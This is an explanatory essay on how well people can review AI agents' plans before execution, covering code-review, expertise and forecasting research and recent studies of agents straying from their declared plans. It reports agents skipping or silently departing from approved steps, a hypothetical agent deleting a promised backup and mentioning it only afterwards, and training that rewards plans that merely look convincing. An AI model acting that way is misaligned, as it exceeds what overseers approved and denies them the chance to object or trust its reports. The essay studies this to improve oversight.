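To foresee that losing the "unsubscribed" field would lead to unwanted email, a reviewer must know that the mailing program reads it. A skilled outsider probably wouldn't know this. An administrator from another company might ask which fields are missing and learn about "unsubscribed", but old tables often contain fields that no program uses any more, and this could be one of them. Nothing in the table shows which programs read the field, and the mailing program may even run on another computer that the administrator has never heard of.

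The owner, by contrast, knows that offers go out every night and that some customers have opted out, but may not know that a field in this table connects the two. The owner and the administrator could probably find the fault together in a few minutes, though perhaps neither would find it alone.

A reviewer who remembers the earlier complaints only has to ask who will get tonight's offers, and doesn't need to understand databases. But that memory helps only with faults that resemble old ones, and it is lost when the reviewer leaves unless someone has written it down.

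### What makes code hard to review

Research on programmers reviewing each other's code shows how much reviewers depend on context. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers at Microsoft, sorted 570 review comments by topic and surveyed 873 programmers. They found that reviewers struggled most to understand the change, especially the reason for it.

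In the survey, 44% of programmers said finding defects was their main reason for reviewing code. Yet only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those pointed out simple slips in logic. Twice as many comments suggested improvements such as clearer code. This doesn't prove that reviewers missed many defects, because nobody knew how many there were. But some interviewees admitted they looked only for "obvious bugs" in code they didn't know well.

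In the survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that people who know the files give different feedback, usually deeper and more detailed. These are opinions, not measurements, but the explanations are plausible. One programmer wrote that reviewing a small change in unfamiliar code often requires reading much more code than the change itself. A five-line plan can require even more reading because each line may affect several programs.

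Authors attach a written description to each change, but some reviewers found these descriptions incomplete. They also ran the code, sent emails and, in 20 to 40% of cases, went to talk to the author. The author usually knew why the change was necessary. An agent can answer questions too, but it has to infer the reasons from the user's request and the files it has read. If the reason for the "unsubscribed" field is in neither, the agent may not know it.

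### Do people with better memories find more defects?

A reviewer who has all the facts must still combine them. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) tested whether working memory affects how well developers review code. Fifty software developers, 46 of them professionals, reviewed one small and two large changes to a text editor that none of them had worked on. The researchers had planted defects in the changes, so they knew what there was to find. Forty-five of the developers also took a memory test that required remembering letters while doing arithmetic.

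Some defects were visible in one place, but others showed up only when a reviewer considered several parts of the code together. For example, one piece of code moved a column on the screen and took the old position first and the new position second. Another piece supplied the positions in the opposite order, though each piece looked fine by itself.

Working memory was related only to finding the second kind of defect, the kind spread over several parts. Kendall's tau, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly, was 0.24 for these defects and about zero for the others. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.24 means that of two participants picked at random, the one with the better memory score has a 62% chance of having found more of these defects.

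Time spent correlated more strongly with finding scattered defects (tau = 0.44). Taking longer may have helped, or people who kept finding defects may have been more willing to continue.

Participants found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the large ones. The changes contained different defects, so the researchers also compared a single type, two values in reversed order. Participants found this defect 76% of the time in the small change. One of the large changes had two such defects, which they found 38% and 32% of the time. The drop from small to large changes was not clearly bigger for people with lower memory scores, so it may have come from reduced effort as well as from overloaded memory.

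The researchers also expected reviews to go faster when related parts of the code appeared close together. One of the three comparisons leaned that way, but none was statistically significant, and the study had fewer than the 60 participants it needed. Order may also affect which files get attention. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* cites an earlier study of open-source projects, in which reviewers were less likely to pay attention to files lower in the list.

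The reviewers in the experiment by Baum and colleagues had all the information they needed on the screen. The mailing fault is also spread over several parts, but the plan doesn't mention one of them, the mailing program. A good working memory helps a reviewer combine facts, but the reviewer still has to know about the mailing program from some source other than the plan.

### How experts hold more in mind

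Experts can get around the usual limits of working memory in their own field. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a chess master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions of about 25 pieces from the middle of real games for five seconds each. On average, the master put about 16 pieces back in the right place, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers arranged the pieces at random, all three did about equally badly.

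The master's advantage therefore came from recognising familiar groups of pieces, each of which he could remember as a single chunk, rather than from a better memory in general. Only three people took part, and other experiments have found that strong players keep some advantage even on random boards. But their much larger advantage on real positions is well established.

Recognition also guides what experts think about. Chase and Simon cite earlier research by Adriaan de Groot, who found that chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players but are much better at picking the ones worth considering. An administrator who immediately asks about missing fields is probably doing the same.

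Experts can keep track of a problem when something interrupts them, and chunking does not explain how. In 1995, Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that experts learn to store new information quickly in long-term memory, along with cues for retrieving it. They called this long-term working memory. Delaney (2018) reports in *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory* that most interruptions do not harm chess players' reasoning, though long and demanding ones harm it slightly. If the theory also applies to plan review, an owner who knows the shop's programs well could take a phone call and then resume the review, while someone new to the shop would probably have to reread the plan.

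A reviewer can remember a plan without being able to judge it. Delaney describes a woman with no chess experience who learned in 50 hours to memorise chess positions. She could put the pieces back, but this skill did not help her play. Likewise, a reviewer who can repeat all five lines of the shop's plan may have no idea what they will lead to.

Psychologists still disagree about how expert memory works. According to template theory, a rival to the theory of long-term working memory, experts store large patterns with empty slots and fill in the details of each new case. Delaney notes that the predictions of long-term working memory theory are sometimes too vague to compare with those of template theory. He also cites evidence that the patterns a chess master recognises at first glance can make it hard for them to consider alternatives. This may be one reason a plan that resembles earlier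 successes can falsely reassure an administrator.

### When can a reviewer trust a hunch?

Experienced people sometimes feel that something is wrong before they can explain why. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when others should trust such feelings. Kahneman had long studied errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose intuitions served them well. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable signs of what will happen, and people must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

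Some nurses in newborn intensive care could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. Their work met both conditions. Stock trading doesn't meet the first, because if public information predicted how a stock would do, its price would already reflect it. A trader may feel as sure as a nurse, but confidence is not a reliable sign that an intuition is right.

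Plan review probably meets the first condition for common kinds of work. Database migrations, for example, tend to go wrong in familiar ways, such as lost fields and changed formats. The agent's behavior is less regular, because its maker can replace the underlying model and the new one may make different mistakes.

The bigger problem is that reviewers get poor feedback on their decisions. A reviewer who refuses a plan never learns whether it would have worked, because nobody carries it out. If they approve a faulty plan, the harm may appear weeks later or seem to come from another program.

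Suppose a reviewer judges 100 plans, 10 of them faulty, and stops 60% of the faulty plans and 20% of the sound ones. The reviewer then stops 6 faulty plans and 18 sound ones, and approves the other 76, of which 4 are faulty. If only one in four such faults is ever discovered, the reviewer sees one failure and 75 apparent successes. Someone who refused 24 of the 100 plans at random would approve seven or eight faulty ones and see about two failures and 74 apparent successes. The two records look almost the same, even though the first reviewer is much better at catching faulty plans.

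Feedback can also be misleading. If the shop owner refuses a sound plan, the agent writes another, and when that one works, the owner may think the refusal was right. Kahneman and Klein describe a more extreme case, in which a doctor in the early 20th century often had a hunch that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

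Reviewers get good feedback on some faults. An agent that can't find a file usually reports the problem within minutes, so regular users can learn which plans won't run. A reviewer who is good at spotting those plans may have no skill at judging plans that run smoothly and do harm later, yet feel just as confident about them. Kahneman and Klein call this kind of uneven skill fractionated expertise, and believe that most professionals have it.

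Organisations could provide some of the missing feedback by trying refused plans on a copy of the data, or by telling reviewers a month later how approved plans turned out. They can also pass on what experts have learned. Researchers asked the nurses about specific cases, identified the signs the nurses had relied on, and used those signs to create a training programme for new nurses.

### What happens when people stop doing the work?

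People can also lose knowledge when they hand their work to a machine. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this argument about industrial plants, where operators monitored automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they develop the knowledge needed to run a process only by using it and seeing what happens. The first operators of automated plants had previously run the process by hand. Bainbridge feared that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would never have the chance to acquire.

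A shop owner who exports the customer list by hand sees the "unsubscribed" column every month. If an agent takes over the job, then two years later the owner may have forgotten the column, and a manager who joined in the meantime may never have seen it.

Operators also need to know what is currently happening. Those who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has had no time to do this. Users who have been doing something else while an agent explores their files may be in the same position when its plan appears.

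Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Since nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, she wanted training to teach general strategies. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

Her paper is mostly argument, and plan reviewers have an advantage over plant operators. An operator may have only minutes to act, but a reviewer can usually look up what they have forgotten, if they realise they have forgotten it.

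In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and go further, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who use agents get less practice in the thinking that good review requires, and that those who learn a job with an agent may never develop the skill. Their evidence includes a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite users' accounts of struggling to stay engaged, and the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues (including Passi), in which programmers had become "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review.

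This evidence is fairly indirect. Writing an essay is different from reviewing a plan, and reduced brain connectivity doesn't necessarily mean that someone has lost a skill. People may also misjudge how much their own abilities have changed. A better test would measure the share of problems reviewers catch before and after several months of delegating their work, and compare these reviewers with others who kept doing the work themselves.

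The claim also covers two problems that need different solutions. A reviewer who has approved 50 prompts in a row may only need a break, but one who no longer remembers how the database works needs practice.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, agents could learn to produce confident, oversimplified plans, which would make careful review even less likely.

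They propose six groups of remedies:

- **Strategic friction:** reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, or state what assumption their approval depends on.
- **Decision design:** people approve only the actions that need human judgement, and review related actions together.
- **Behavioural monitoring:** organisations track how long reviews take and plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.
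- **Training and exercises:** reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- **Workload and scheduling:** reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs.
- **Role design:** organisations choose reviewers who know the subject and don't benefit from approving, and drop output targets that discourage careful review.

Regularly working without AI is the most direct remedy for lost knowledge, and resembles Bainbridge's idea of controlling the plant by hand. Planted errors could give reviewers the quick, clear feedback they otherwise lack. But the paper does not test these remedies, and some have obvious drawbacks. It acknowledges that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge reviewers' performance. Doing the work by hand also uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

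### Can reviewing build new skills?

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan with many steps while an agent carries it out. They also think agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't show that it won't happen.

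There is some evidence that reviewers can improve. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues did better once they had seen how their first solutions turned out. In Baum and colleagues' study, people who reviewed code more often tended to find more of the scattered defects (tau = 0.31), though this may be because good reviewers are given more reviews.

Reviewing can also give people knowledge of a particular system, which the outside administrator lacked. All but one of the 17 people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed gave learning as one of their reasons for reviewing code. One tester said that reading reviews showed which parts of a program must change to add a feature. But these reviewers worked on software themselves and could talk to the person who wrote the code. Someone who only approves an agent's plans gets less practice and may learn less from each review.

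Reviewers may instead get better at questioning the agent, which can partly make up for knowledge they have lost. An owner who has forgotten about the mailing program could still find out about it by asking "Which programs read this table?" before every move.

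## How well do experts judge proposals before the results are in?

People who review AI agents' plans rarely learn how good their judgement was. In several other fields, researchers have compared experts' judgements of written proposals with what happened later. Experts asked to pick the more successful of two research ideas did no better than guessing. Experts' forecasts of an experiment's results were quite accurate, but only after researchers averaged them.

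### Research ideas before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, followed 43 research ideas about new ways to word instructions to language models. People had written 19 of the ideas, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. In an earlier study, experts had scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a person or the model had written them. The researchers then randomly assigned each idea to an expert, who spent about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper on the results. A panel of 58 experts scored the papers and code in 181 reviews, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

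| Average score | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, as finished work | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, as finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure as proposals, but slightly lower as finished work. The study shows that the experts' preference for the AI ideas disappeared once there were results, but not that the human ideas were better, because with 43 ideas the slight difference in the final scores could be due to chance. Regression to the mean, in which things chosen for their high scores do worse the second time, is an unlikely explanation because the researchers did not choose the ideas for their scores.

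A proposal's score was also a poor guide to how that idea would turn out. The proposal scores and the final scores were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to end up less exciting than the others. Part of this may be noise, since only a few people scored each idea and the final scores are opinions too.

Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that their success was "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers of the finished work could see, for example, that an elaborate way of making a model more empathetic was hardly better than a basic one. They also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, and methods that needed a lot of computing power or would not work well elsewhere. The proposal reviewers had almost entirely overlooked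 these problems, although a careful reader could probably have found some of them in the proposals.

Some proposals also promised work that was too expensive to do. Six of the AI ideas called for people to rate the model's answers, but the experts who carried them out used automatic ratings instead. In one case, a reviewer had praised the proposal's plan to recruit native speakers of several languages. Leaving out these six ideas did not change the study's conclusions.

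### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave experts a narrower task. They took pairs of competing methods from published AI papers, removed the results from the descriptions and asked which method had done better on a set of standard tests. Twenty-five researchers judged 45 pairs, with five people on each pair. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair, and most had published on the topic they were judging.

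The majority of the five experts picked the winner in 48.9% of pairs, when guessing would be right half the time. The sample is small, and experts who are really right 60% of the time would do this badly about once in twelve attempts, but any skill they had was modest. Each expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time, which is weak evidence of a shared sense of what works, because the figure would be 69% if all five had guessed at random. The experts were often misled when the more mathematically complex method was the worse one.

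The researchers trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It got 64.4% of the same pairs right, and 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs. Models without this training scored close to 50%, but the researchers scored them more strictly than they scored the experts, counting an answer as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places.

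The trained model had learned from thousands of cases with known outcomes. Expert intuition also depends on this kind of feedback, but reviewers rarely get it. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result, with small trained models matching or beating the most capable general ones. Both studies trained their models on published results, but Wen and colleagues also tested theirs on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, where it was 63.6% accurate.

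### Why the average forecast beats most forecasters

In DellaVigna and Pope's *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), experts forecast a number instead of choosing a winner. The two economists tested how hard people would work at an online task under different monetary and non-monetary incentives. They recruited 9,800 participants, according to their VoxEU article, and asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of 15 versions of the task.

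The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the actual results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. There is a mathematical reason why averaging helps:

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of the average forecast + spread of the forecasts around their average

Suppose the result is 100 and three people forecast 80, 95 and 140. They are off by 20, 5 and 40, but their average forecast is 105, which is off by only 5. Averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone makes. If three people review the shop's plan and none of them thinks of the mailing program, combining their judgements will not reveal the fault.

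Choosing a more eminent reviewer may not help either. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, an expert's academic rank, field and number of citations were unrelated to accuracy. Experts as a group forecast the size of the effects better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the incentives from most to least effective. DellaVigna and Pope also used non-experts' effort and accuracy on other forecasts, among other measures, to identify a group who then outperformed the experts.

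### Grant reviewers who disagree

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks scientists to score research proposals and uses the scores to decide which to fund. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reproduced this process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree in their scores or their written comments. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

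Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* reports that all the applications had eventually won funding, some at the first attempt and some after revision. That makes agreement harder, because people who can easily tell a good proposal from a terrible one may still disagree about two good ones. But agreement was also low when 412 scientists judged 48 proposals, half of which the NIH had turned down.

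Disagreement between reviewers limits how accurate a single reviewer can be. If two reviewers' scores correlate at r and their errors are independent, one reviewer's score can correlate with the eventual outcome at √r at most. If r is 0.09, the limit is 0.3. Reviewers who agree can still be wrong, because they can share the same mistake.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* compares reviewers' scores with what the funded projects went on to produce, and finds that the scores were poor predictors of productivity. Unfunded proposals have no such record, so the comparison cannot show whether reviewers were right to reject them.

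### Checking predictions about mines and roads

Many governments require an environmental impact assessment before they approve a large project. Unlike a five-line plan, it is a long report in which specialists predict the project's effects one by one. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) examined 865 of these predictions from 28 British projects, using site visits, interviews and documents. The auditors could check 488 of them, and 79% of those were accurate or nearly accurate.

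The other 377 predictions could not be checked, mostly because data were missing, the wording was vague or the effects depended on time. Depending on how many of these were right, the share of all predictions that were accurate could be anywhere from 44% to 88%. The 79% figure would also be less impressive if many of the predictions were easy to get right, such as a prediction that a project would have no significant effect on traffic.

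An earlier audit of Australian projects, limited to predictions specific enough to test with numbers, found an average accuracy of 44%. Accuracy fell to 33% where the impact turned out worse than expected, which suggests that specialists were least accurate in the cases that mattered most. These percentages measure how close the predicted values came to the actual ones, so they are not comparable with the British figure.

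The British auditors found only six impacts that nobody had predicted. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, published by EIANZ, the professional institute for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, also describes missed impacts as rare and over- and underestimates as common. The fault in the shop's plan is a missed impact, the rarer kind of error. Specialists who work through every type of impact may avoid such omissions more easily than an owner who reads five lines.

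### The planning fallacy and reference classes

Forecasts of a project's benefits are often too high. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compared the economic forecasts for three coal mines in British Columbia with the mines' actual performance. The mines produced only 59% of the predicted jobs and 34% of the predicted tax revenue. The government had approved them, though they lie in the habitat of endangered caribou, partly because of these expected benefits.

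The planning fallacy, named by Kahneman and Tversky, is the tendency to underestimate how long a plan will take and how much it will cost, even when similar plans have overrun. People think through the steps of the plan in front of them and pay little attention to how other plans went. Overestimating benefits is a related mistake. This mistake may not fully explain the mines, because a company that needs approval also has a reason to exaggerate. Governments that favour the projects with the highest forecasts will also tend to choose ones whose forecasts were too high, even if forecasters are unbiased on average.

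In reference-class forecasting, the reviewer picks a group of similar past projects, finds out how they turned out, and uses those results as the first estimate. They adjust it only if they have good evidence that the new project is different.

Suppose a company proposes another coal mine in British Columbia and forecasts 400 jobs and $20 million a year in tax. Using the three earlier mines as the reference class, the reviewer would expect

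400 × 0.59 = 236 jobs

$20 million × 0.34 = $6.8 million a year

If the reviewer thinks the damage is acceptable only for at least $10 million a year, the company's forecast supports approval but the adjusted one does not. Three mines are a very small class, and their average doesn't show how much results vary. A class of all Canadian mines would contain more cases, but they would be less similar to the proposed mine.

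The shop owner could do the same if they knew that, say, 15 of 100 earlier database moves had needed repairs. A 15% chance of trouble is a better starting point than how sensible the five lines sound, although it doesn't identify the mailing program as the problem.

### Why records of past approvals can mislead

An organisation can't calculate what share of faulty plans its reviewers catch, even if it records how every approved plan turned out, because rejected plans have no outcomes. Suppose a reviewer approves 80 plans out of 100, and 8 of the 80 turn out to be faulty. The reviewer's catch rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 20 rejected plans was faulty, to 71% (20 out of 28), if all of them were.

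If the organisation tries out 10 of the 20 rejected plans, picked at random, on a copy of the data and 4 turn out to be faulty, then about 8 of the 20 were probably faulty. The catch rate is then about 8 out of 16, or 50%, and the false alarm rate is about 12 out of 84, or 14%. Si and colleagues avoided the problem similarly, by having experts carry out ideas whether or not reviewers had liked them. The same problem arises in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a market on what will happen if a condition is met has to refund the bets if the condition isn't met.

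People can see how an approved plan turned out, but knowing the outcome distorts how they judge the decision to approve it. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after an event, that it was more predictable than it was. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how a historical conflict had ended gave that ending a higher probability than people who didn't know. They also had trouble ignoring what they knew when asked to. After the unwanted mailing, the shop owner may feel that anyone should have thought of the "unsubscribed" field.

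Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the person who made it could not have known what would happen. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people rated the same medical decision higher when the patient did well. If the shop's mailing program happened to halt at the missing field, nobody would criticise the owner for approving the plan, even though the owner would have read the same five lines and checked just as little.

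Reviewers can reduce both distortions by writing down in advance how likely they think a plan is to go wrong, and why. If a reviewer gives 50 plans a 10% chance of going wrong and about five do, the estimates were sound, however bad those five plans now look. This comparison works only over many decisions, and a shop owner makes very few of this kind.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

Forecasting contests avoid much of this trouble, because contestants give probabilities in advance and organisers later settle each question by a fixed rule. AI systems now do about as well in these contests as the best people. In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters competed as a team against the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due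 to chance. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the summer 2026 contest, four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. In September, an AI also won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Hindustan Times, 2026).

Averaging helped the bots only up to a point. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points per question behind the professionals, much further behind than a team of the ten best.

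ForecastBench, an ongoing test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) gives scores of 68.8 for the best AI systems, 68.9 for superforecasters and 62.8 for ordinary people. Even the best are far from the perfect score of 100, and always answering 50% would score 50. The superforecasters last took part in 2024 and answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

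### Why this skill may not carry over to plans

A forecaster is told which event to predict. If the question were "Will any customer who has opted out get an offer tonight?", an AI forecaster that could read the mailing program would probably get it right. The reviewer of the five-line plan isn't given that question, and their main difficulty is thinking of it among all the others the plan could raise.

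A reviewer also needs to know what will happen if the agent carries out the plan, compared with what will happen if it doesn't. Most questions in forecasting contests don't include an "if" condition. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told him that the systems were probably improving but were still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions.

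Even a correct answer to an "if" question may not show what a plan causes. Suppose shops usually move their records when the old database has started to fail. Shops that move their records will lose more orders than shops that don't, and a forecaster could correctly predict this even though the move itself does no harm. To separate a decision's effects from the circumstances that led to it, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

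*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that language models' forecasting ability depends heavily on a question's subject and wording. Progress in AI has been especially hard to forecast. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, which turned out to be far too low.

Experiments, which do measure what an action causes, provide better evidence of carry-over. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and its predictions were at least as good as human forecasters'. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested models on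 economics studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended, and more capable models seemed to do better. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, which has a $500,000 prize pool, opens in December 2026 and will score forecasts of trials made from the researchers' written plans. In all these cases, though, the researchers have already decided which effect to measure, while an agent's plan can cause harm where nobody thought to look.

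## What changes when an AI model writes the plan?

A reviewer could correctly predict a plan's consequences and still be wrong about what will happen, because the AI agent may not do what the plan describes. The plan may also read well without being sound if developers trained the model by rewarding text that people approve of.

### Do agents carry out the plans they write?

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three recent models write plans and then act on them in four sets of test tasks. One set was in a simulated household, one involved repairing real software and two involved using websites. Each model could see its plan as it worked but didn't have to follow it. A program then checked whether the model had carried out every step in the planned order, allowing other actions in between.

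Agents followed the plan in only 12 to 45% of runs on the household tasks, the software repairs and one set of website tasks, depending on the model and the tasks. On the other set of website tasks, they followed it in 42 to 68% of runs. Agents were less likely to follow longer plans. On the household tasks, they followed 37 to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21% of those with six or seven.

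This test is strict, since one missed step fails the whole plan. If an agent carries out each step as planned 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete a five-step plan as written 44% of the time (0.85⁵) and a ten-step plan 20% of the time. The low figures are therefore consistent with agents following most of their steps. The program agreed only weakly with two people who checked 100 of the runs, but those two agreed with each other only slightly better. Even with a full record of what an agent did, it can be hard to tell whether it followed its plan.

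Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 real sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. In the 2,646 sessions where they could compare a stated plan with the log of actions, agents left an average of 27.7% of the planned steps undone. This figure is rough, partly because the researchers sorted steps into six broad types, such as reading, editing and running commands, so they couldn't tell whether an agent had edited the file it had named. The AI model that picked out the planned steps also invented about one in five of them. Many of the plans were remarks the agent made along the way, which no user had approved.

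Evidence also suggests that newer models follow plans closely. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents pairs of plans that differed only in which of two records to look up first. In customer-service tasks for a shop, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna chose record A in 91% of runs when the plan put A first and in 0.3% when it put B first. But the experiment measured a single choice, and the agent had not written the plan itself. An agent may follow a clear instruction about what to do next and still drift from a long plan over dozens of actions.

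Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, suggest one reason for such drift. As an agent works, file contents and error messages are added to the text the model reads, and the plan becomes a smaller part of it. When the researchers repeated the plan every five steps, agents solved more problems.

A stronger remedy is to have the surrounding program hand out the steps, so that the agent can't skip ahead. When Oota and colleagues tried this, one model's success rate rose from 48% to 92% on household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repair. The best method for household tasks tried several plans and kept the best result, so the extra attempts probably explain part of that gain. For agents that operate a screen, *PACT* (2026) describes another approach, training them on cases where the plan was right but the action didn't match it.

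### When is it right to depart from a plan?

It is sometimes better for an agent to depart from its plan. Suppose the shop's agent starts copying records, notices the "unsubscribed" field and adds it to the new table. This departs from line 1, but the owner would be glad of the change.

In the sessions Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, developers were no more likely to change or remove an agent's code later when the agent had strayed further from its plan. Liu and colleagues found both good and bad departures in 21,120 runs of a software-repair agent. The agent's standard instructions contained a four-phase plan: find the faulty code, write a test that reproduces the fault, fix the fault and check the fix. With GPT-5 mini, the agent often skipped the reproducing test on easy problems but followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which seems sensible. The agent also solved some problems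 only when it had no plan. With the plan, it wrote a wrong test and kept failing it. But removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four models, and a plan missing an important phase could be worse than none.

An agent that gets stuck may have to revise its plan, which can make success more likely but also move the work further from what a reviewer approved. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) let agents revise their plans once when a step on a website failed. The agents completed more tasks, but the share of steps in their plans with no counterpart in the human-written plan rose from 29% to 35%.

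Honest replanning differs from an unannounced departure in that the person who approved the plan finds out in time to object. If the shop's agent adds a field and mentions it, the owner loses nothing. But if the agent runs out of disk space and deletes the old database to make room, it removes the backup promised in line 5, which may have been the owner's main reason for approving the plan. Mentioning the deletion in the final report would be too late for the owner to object.

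*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, contains a rule for such cases. A plan does not by itself authorise the agent to act, and a change made after authorisation may need a new check. Under a rule like this, the agent could change how it copies the records without asking, but would have to stop before giving up the backup. The system also keeps a record of what the agent does, separate from its plan.

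None of these studies counted how often agents announced a change before making it. Reviewers would learn more from that number than from the share of steps an agent skips.

### Can the plan work as written?

Sometimes an agent has to depart from its plan because the plan is impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested for this with 50 planning problems. The models read the rules in plain English, while a hidden formal version determined whether each action was allowed at that point. In one group of problems, the model had to assign patients to hospital beds. Moving a patient leaves a dirty bed behind, so a later step that uses that bed may fail even though it looks fine by itself.

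Depending on the prompt, 46 to 64% of the plans for solvable problems contained an action that the rules did not allow at that point. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of these problems when it wrote the whole plan in advance. When models acted one step at a time and a single forbidden action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%. These models could check the current situation before each action, but did so only 7% of the time.

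These error rates are out of date because they come from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 models, which don't reason at length before answering. Newer models probably do much better. The test also included ten problems with no solution, and the results show why a reviewer should ask whether a model can recognise an impossible task. These models did so in only 32 of 360 attempts, and usually produced a plan in the rest. They almost never called a solvable problem impossible. A plan from one of them was therefore almost no evidence that the task could be done. If a reviewer knew that one problem in five was impossible, seeing a plan should have lowered their estimate of that chance only from 20% to about 19%.

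A plan's apparent quality was not much better evidence of whether it would succeed. Oota and colleagues had an AI model grade plans for the household tasks from 0 to 3. The grades barely predicted which tasks succeeded, with correlations of at most 0.18. DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged 2.84 under two methods of carrying them out, but one method succeeded in 48% of tasks and the other in 64%. Most plans scored highly, which makes a strong correlation harder to find, and a person might grade them differently. But the experts who scored research proposals in the study by Si and colleagues were also poor at predicting how the work would turn out.

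### How can training favour plans that look good?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgements, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This works well when people can recognise a good answer, but when they can't, it may make answers more convincing without making them better.

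Suppose half of an agent's plans are sound, and reviewers approve 90% of the sound plans and 40% of the faulty ones. The approval rate is

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

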